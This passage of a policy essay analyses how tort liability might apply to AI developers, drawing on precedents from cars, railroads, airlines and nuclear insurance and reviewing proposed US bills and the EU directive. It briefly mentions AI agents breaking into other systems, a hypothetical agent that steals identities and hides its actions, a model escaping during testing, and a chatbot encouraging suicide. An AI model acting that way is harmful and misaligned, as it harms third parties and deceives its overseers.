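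But the index tracks the world's best model, so it would not fall if a hospital gave up an AI tool it could not insure, a start-up closed, or teenagers lost access to a chatbot. It also cannot show how fast models would have improved without lawsuits.

Legal delays also make current payouts look smaller relative to a growing company's revenue. In the Tesla case, the crash happened in 2019, the verdict came in 2025, and the appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026. Suppose an AI company's revenue triples every year, and it pays for the harm it causes three years later. Revenue will have grown 27-fold by then, so harm equal to 10% of revenue in the year it happened will take less than 0.4% of revenue to pay for. Liability would look trivial while growth continued, but payments would rise to the full 10% of revenue within three years of growth stopping.

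Companies' response to liability may also change as the amounts rise, as it did in Viscusi and Moore's study of research spending and, more abruptly, at DuPont. Damages equal to a day's revenue are probably far too small to make an AI company cancel a product, so its response to them gives almost no information about what amount would.

Claims over users' suicides could far exceed OpenAI's reported insurance. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Most of these people would have had such thoughts without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. But if courts held OpenAI responsible for 1,000 deaths at $10 million each, it would owe $10 billion, about 33 times its reported insurance.

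Courts can also slow a company without making it pay much. Some of the states that sued in October want judges to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). No judge has granted this, and it is far from clear that consumer protection law allows it. Such an order could slow OpenAI's research more than all the payments in the table combined.

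## How far the precedents carry over to AI

Carmakers and airlines could usually pay the people they hurt, directly or through insurers, and victims mostly knew whom to sue and where. Cars and aircraft also stayed much the same for years. AI may differ on all these points. Most of the differences would make liability weaker than it was for cars, so they give more reason to doubt that lawsuits can keep AI safe than to fear that lawsuits will destroy it.

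### Harm larger than any company can pay

The attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and Congress stepped in because the airlines' insurance could not cover the claims. A pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help could kill far more. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), judges also sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think full liability would be unfair. Victims might then collect less than the company could pay.

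The judgment-proof model predicts that such a company will take too little care, and that negligence handles the problem better than strict liability. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* applies this to a developer worth $5 billion whose AI model might do $200 billion of damage. The chance of such damage is 2% without precautions. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns are calculated from Ramakrishnan's figures.

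| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would want the comprehensive programme. Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one, because it can never lose more than its $5 billion. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a strong reason to do more, since a court may not hold a careful company liable.

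On these figures, that is only half right. If courts require the advanced programme, the developer spends $50 million and owes nothing after a disaster, which is cheaper than the basic programme's $60 million. If courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer saves $140 million by staying with the basic one and risking bankruptcy. The comprehensive programme would pay for itself only if the developer were worth at least $30 billion. The largest developers are worth far more than that, but the damage could also exceed $200 billion.

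Ramakrishnan also considers the period between a disaster and the verdict, when a developer that expects to go bankrupt anyway has little to lose by releasing a riskier model that might earn enough to pay the damages. A carmaker in that position would need years to design and build a new car, but an AI company might have its next model ready within weeks.

Another problem is that liability works through each company's own estimate of the risk. Suppose five developers could each earn $2 billion from similar models, and their estimates of the expected harm run from $1 billion to $20 billion. Only the most optimistic developer releases its model, and its estimate is probably too low. Van der Merwe and colleagues take this as a reason for safety rules that bind every developer, whatever it believes about its own model.

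### Blame shared between developer and deployer

A carmaker chooses its suppliers and sells the finished car, but with an AI product, one company may build the model, another may change it, a business may deploy it and a user may give it instructions.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals strangers' identities and hides what it is doing. The user was not careless, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill for such cases. It would make the developer liable for conduct by the AI that would make a person liable, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct.

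Product liability already has rules for shared blame. Sharkey cites a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that another company had fitted. Sharkey suggests asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If a safeguard would cost a developer $1 million to build into a model, but 5,000 businesses would each have to spend $2,000 to add their own ($10 million in all), the developer should be liable under this test. If the harm came from one hospital's faulty patient records, the hospital should be liable because it could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

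The AI LEAD Act, the bill that would classify AI systems as products, would let a deployer ask to be dismissed from a lawsuit if the developer is available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). Many states already have a similar rule for shops that sell defective goods. The rule would give a hospital a reason to buy from a rich developer, since a start-up's bankruptcy could leave the hospital facing the claim alone, as Vitek's bankruptcy left DuPont. That would partly offset the price advantage that liability gives to firms that can't pay damages, but it would also put small developers at a disadvantage.

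### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run a copy. A carmaker can recall a car, and Snap could delete its speed filter, but a developer can't change or withdraw copies on other people's computers.

Victims may also struggle to prove which model caused their harm. A developer may have a record of a cyberattack carried out with a chatbot it hosts, but it has no such record of what people do with a model they have downloaded. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers an incentive to release models in the riskier way. A negligence rule weakens that incentive, because a jury may decide that publishing the model's weights was itself careless.

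Earlier industries found similar ways to reduce their liability. The file-swapping company Grokster avoided keeping a central index, and lost in court only because it had encouraged people to infringe copyright. A developer that only publishes a model may not have encouraged misuse. When factory-built aircraft became expensive, some buyers turned to kits, whose sellers were harder to sue. Liability could similarly push AI users towards downloaded models, which no company monitors for misuse.

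Liability could also stop solvent companies from publishing model weights. A free download, like Craigslist's personal ads, earns little or nothing, so even a small liability would exceed the revenue. Researchers and small businesses might lose a great deal if the weights were withheld. Ramakrishnan regards such benefits to others as a main argument against strict liability, which makes the developer pay for the harm without crediting it for those benefits. Under negligence, judges can limit a developer's duty where they think the benefits are large.

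### Rivals abroad

In September 2026 Josh Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. Most of the other Republicans were more worried about China. Joni Ernst said, "What we don’t want to do is fall behind China," according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

The history of cars suggests that this worry is too broad. Toyota could be sued in American courts over the cars it sold in the United States, just as Ford could. A foreign newcomer does have fewer past sales to be sued over, but AI companies are all too young for that to matter much.

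A Chinese developer that sells to Americans would also be liable, if a court could reach it. The AI LEAD Act would bar foreign developers from deploying their systems in the United States unless they named an American agent to receive legal papers, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Having an agent lets a case begin but doesn't guarantee that the plaintiff can collect any money. A court also can't undo past downloads of a model. But an American business that runs a Chinese model on its own computers is easy to sue, which gives it a reason to choose the model carefully.

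The more serious worry is that liability might slow research at American laboratories and let Chinese ones overtake them, even without selling anything in the United States. That depends on how much the American laboratories have to pay. Payments equal to a few days' or even months' revenue have not visibly slowed anyone, but a court order to stop developing a model could.

### Courts slower than models

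Tesla's appeal over a 2019 crash was still pending in the summer of 2026. At that pace, a developer will have replaced a model long before a court decides whether it was defective. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that most claims end in settlements, so courts rarely get to explain what the law requires. According to Ramakrishnan, as of 2026 no state court had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

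Defenders of lawsuits reply that a general duty of care covers products invented after judges first stated it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's hearing that this adaptability was the "genius" of judge-made law. An essay in Big Think points out that Adam Raine's parents could sue OpenAI without waiting for a law on chatbots. Ohm and the essay are right that old duties apply to new products, as *MacPherson* did to cars designed after the ruling. But a duty to take reasonable care gives a developer little guidance until somebody works out what careful testing of a new model involves.

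Some AI systems also change after their release. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* warns that a chatbot safe at launch may become harmful after taking in new data. Drug law offers a partial answer. Sharkey notes that a drug company must keep watching for side effects after its product is on sale and update the label when it finds a serious one.

Fast change even helps AI companies in one respect. Makers of small aircraft were sued over planes they had sold decades earlier, which helped ruin their market. An AI developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers after a year or two, so unless it has published the weights, liability for old products should be a much smaller problem.

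### Courts that made way for railroads

Judges and legislators change the law to suit technologies they value. People who cite cars as a precedent overlook this when they treat the law as given and ask whether the technology survived it.

*The Memory of Man Runneth Not to the Contrary* (Schweber, 2009) describes how enthusiasm for technological progress became a basis for rethinking the law in Illinois in the 1850s. Schweber calls the result a "duty to get out of the way", according to Big Think. Under older rules, a railroad would probably have had to fence its tracks to keep animals off, but courts in northern states left the fencing to the neighbouring farmers. Carriers had been strictly liable for their customers' goods, but railroad passengers had to protect their own cargo from bumps. Schweber's *Legal Change and Social Order* (2009) attributes the shift to a new idea of citizenship,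 which judges with ties to the new economy wrote into law.

Gifford argues more broadly that American courts replaced an older standard of strict liability with negligence in the mid-nineteenth century because machines were causing far worse injuries and people badly wanted railroads. He thinks investors would probably have put up less money under the old rules. The historians Morton Horwitz and Lawrence Friedman had earlier described the change as a subsidy to industry. An 1853 Tennessee opinion partly supports this account. The court wanted "the most perfect safety", but also rules that would not deter people from investing in railroads. It ruled for a passenger whom the railroad had carelessly thrown from a train.

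Other scholars doubt there was such a subsidy. Gary Schwartz found that courts in California and New Hampshire often let victims win against railroads and other new industries. Richard Posner surveyed opinions from 1875 to 1905 and found no systematic bias towards industrial growth. According to Open Casebook, Richard Epstein objected that industrialists could not know whether they would next be suing or being sued. Rabin (2002) thinks Schwartz mostly read the record correctly, but notes that courts often spared defendants by ruling that they had owed the victim no duty.

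In 1855 the Illinois legislature required railroads to fence their tracks, only a few years after courts had excused them. Courts later became stricter with carmakers too. Enthusiasm for a new technology may therefore bring it lenient treatment for some years, but not permanently.

Governments capped airlines' liability to help a young industry, and Congress later changed liability law to help the makers of vaccines, small aircraft and implant materials. These industries survived partly because the law changed, so their survival doesn't show that the original law was harmless. These changes may even be reassuring, since they suggest that voters are unlikely to let bad liability rules destroy something they want.

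Help from Congress can come late, however. Congress protected the airlines within 11 days of the 2001 attacks, but passed its vaccine law about four years after the suits began to multiply. It protected implant suppliers eight years after Vitek's bankruptcy, and makers of small aircraft 16 years after their sales peaked. It never passed a law to protect Bendectin. AI companies have plenty of money for lobbying, but attorneys general from both parties are suing OpenAI, so the law may not accommodate AI as it did railroads.

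### What scholars take from history

Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, sees a different pattern in the same history. Judges gave victims new rights when cars exposed the public to new dangers, and again when factories began to mass-produce goods. Sharkey thinks they should do the same for people harmed by AI, and wants AI treated like a drug, with a safety review before release and lawsuits afterwards. Courts would decide whether an AI system is a product based on how widely it could spread harm, rather than whether it is a physical object.

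Liability appeals to Sharkey mainly because of the information it produces. A drug trial covers a limited group of patients, and lawsuits can uncover dangers that appear only when far more people take the drug. Ramakrishnan worries that liability will also discourage companies from looking for dangers. A developer that tests for a danger creates evidence that it knew about the danger, and a jury may punish it for releasing the model anyway.

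Lawsuits are good at revealing what a company already knows, but they can make it less willing to learn more. The history of cars shows both effects. A lawsuit exposed General Motors' faulty ignition switch, while companies learned from the Pinto case that a written estimate of deaths could be used against them. Reluctance to learn about risks matters more for AI, because developers have most of the expertise needed to find the dangers. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase damages if a developer harmed somebody and had not hired independent investigators to look for that kind of risk.

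Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the foundation of AI liability mainly because it is broad. Product liability may not cover a model that escapes during testing or is stolen, but negligence does, at least for physical injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks it cannot be the main safeguard, because dangerous capabilities are emerging and lawsuits come after the harm.

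Weil favours strict liability. When a driver hits somebody, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects them to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer followed standard safety practices but not whether it should have built the model at all. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it negligent to sell something too dangerous for anyone to use, as Pennsylvania's highest court said of drugs in 2014. This is a fair point about what courts may do, but Weil doubts that they usually do it, and the history of car cases gives that doubt some support.

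Weil's most distinctive idea deals with disasters too large to pay for. Courts would charge developers for that risk in advance, by adding punitive damages when a model does smaller harm that has something in common with the feared disaster. The simplest calculation behind the idea is

punitive award = h × q(H − A) / C

where h is the harm in the case, q the chance of a disaster, H its cost and A what the developer could pay. C is the total harm expected from all the smaller cases. Over all those cases, the awards add up to the expected damage that nobody could collect after the disaster.

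Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a model that will probably cause $1 billion of smaller harms and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The developer could not pay $950 billion of the disaster's damage, so the expected unpaid damage is $95 million. If that amount is divided among the victims of the smaller harms in proportion to their losses, a victim who lost $1 million would receive an extra $95,000. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100, the extra award would be $9.5 million.

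The main difficulty with the proposal is that, to set the punitive award, somebody has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened. Reasonable estimates could differ a hundredfold, and a regulator might be better placed than a jury to choose one. Weil argues that liability works well when experts disagree about AI's dangers, because courts only have to deal with harm that has happened, but that is true only of ordinary damages. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above about nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

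Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, are more cautious about liability. Frazier supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. According to Weil's reply to him, Frazier feared that conflicting state liability laws would hold back innovation and hurt small developers, and doubted that judges had the technical knowledge to apply them consistently. Weil argued that under strict liability a company has the same incentive in every state, which is to make its systems safe enough to justify the cost of the harm they do.

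Ball expects software's protection from liability to erode for AI whatever Congress does, because judges can extend old rules without a new statute. Hyperdimensional sets out several alternatives, including safety standards written by an industry body that would protect the companies following them. AI systems could also negotiate a separate contract for each business customer, with the developer accepting more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. Contracts could divide losses sensibly between a developer and its customers, but they are a much less convincing solution for third parties such as Hugging Face, which had no contract covering the agent that broke into its systems.

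Weil thinks people overstate the danger to innovation, since a technology as valuable as AI will attract investment even if developers pay for its harms. This argument fits the history of cars, which had wide profit margins, but it fits the DuPont case poorly because a supplier can leave a valuable market if its own share of the value is tiny.

### The proposals beside their precedents

The AI LEAD Act follows ordinary product liability closely. Parts of it come from a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that has long campaigned to limit lawsuits, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. Developers could not have raised their earlier prices to cover that liability, and economic theory predicts that the risk of bankruptcy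 is greatest in such cases.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their AI agents cause (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). *MacPherson* did much the same for people who had not bought their car from its maker. Trahan had earlier angered progressives by co-writing a draft bill that would freeze state regulation of AI development (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026).

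Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had said it would cover reckless design and deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill might add less to existing law than its criminal penalties suggest.

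Other bills would reduce liability. One from Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect a developer from suits when licensed professionals use its AI, as long as the developer publishes a description of the model and its main design specifications, according to PYMNTS. This resembles the copyright safe harbour. It makes sense where a doctor can check the AI's advice, but less so where the doctor cannot see why the advice is wrong.

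Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, differs most from its precedents. Airlines accepted a presumption of fault in return for a cap on their liability, and a tax on vaccines funds compensation for people injured by them. The Illinois bill would have shielded qualifying developers from claims over incidents that killed 100 or more people, without creating a fund for the victims' families. In September 2026 OpenAI told Roll Call that it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", which leaves open how much liability it would accept.

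| Proposal | Closest precedent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Strict product liability in the 1960s | Comes while the industry is young, and covers past harm |
| CLAIM Act draft | *MacPherson* | Concerns what an agent does, not a broken part |
| Lummis's bill | Copyright safe harbour | Applies only when licensed professionals use the AI |
| Illinois SB 3444 | The airlines' liability cap | Removes liability for the largest harms and gives victims nothing in return |

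The EU has already broadened liability with its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A person doesn't have to prove carelessness to claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or for damage to private property or data. If a company refuses to hand over evidence, the court can presume that its product was defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can often sue the importer instead.

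The directive also limits liability in familiar ways. People normally cannot bring claims more than ten years after the product went on sale, much as American law bars claims over small aircraft after 18 years. A developer can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this may become a common defence for AI. Free open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it as part of a business.

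Europe's new product liability rules cover AI systems. Hyperdimensional says they don't, apparently confusing them with the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal from 2022 that the European Commission withdrew in 2025. That proposal was for people who could not use product liability, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program. They would still have had to show that a company was at fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI's decision.

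The Commission said governments were unlikely to agree on the proposal, and business groups argued that it duplicated other laws. Axel Voss, who was in charge of it in the European Parliament, objected that withdrawing it would create legal uncertainty and benefit the largest technology companies. Voss is right that victims whose claims fall outside product liability law now depend on 27 national legal systems. But the withdrawal matters mainly for discrimination and financial losses, because the Product Liability Directive covers most physical injuries.

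### The nuclear model

Ball has suggested that insurance like the American nuclear industry's might eventually cover catastrophic risks from AI. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created that system because insurers would insure a nuclear plant for only $60 million, and companies would not build reactors without more protection. Congress added $500 million of public money and capped liability at the total, $560 million.

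The industry now pays for the protection itself. The operator of each large plant buys $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's roughly 95 large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. Liability is capped at the combined total, about $16 billion. After a serious release of radiation, victims don't have to prove carelessness. The operator's cover also pays if a supplier was to blame, a rule that would have spared DuPont. Congress has promised to act if the damage exceeds the cap, but has not committed a specific sum.

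Sharing the cost of accidents gives each operator a reason to care about its competitors' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up its own organisation to inspect plants. That accident cost the insurers only about $71 million, so the shared layer of cover remains untested. It would not have covered Fukushima, where Japan's government in 2016 expected compensation and decontamination to cost about $120 billion, more than seven times the American pool.

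The cap on nuclear liability did not guarantee the industry's growth. American utilities stopped ordering new reactors in 1978 and did not resume for about three decades, mainly because of high construction costs, long delays and weak demand for electricity. Nuclear power is therefore a counterexample to the claim that technologies flourish when the law limits liability for them.

An AI pool would have far fewer members. If five developers had to supply $16 billion, each would owe $3.2 billion, which the largest could afford. But the developer that caused the accident might already be bankrupt, and the others might face claims of their own if they had used the same faulty methods. The table shows how much would remain unpaid even if the pool supplied the full $16 billion.

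| Damage | Share the pool could pay | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | All of it | Nothing |
| $200 billion | 8% | $184 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1.6% | $984 billion |

If a disaster caused a trillion dollars in losses and the pool divided its money in proportion to them, a family that had lost $5 million would receive $80,000. Taxpayers would have to cover the rest, as they did for most victims' families after September 2001, or the victims would bear it themselves. To pay every claim in full, each of the five developers would have to contribute $200 billion, twice the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026.

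With a $16 billion cap, a developer would save nothing in damages by taking a precaution that turned a trillion-dollar disaster into a $200 billion one. The nuclear industry has the same problem, which Congress addresses through regulation rather than liability. A federal regulator licenses every reactor and keeps its own inspectors at each working plant.
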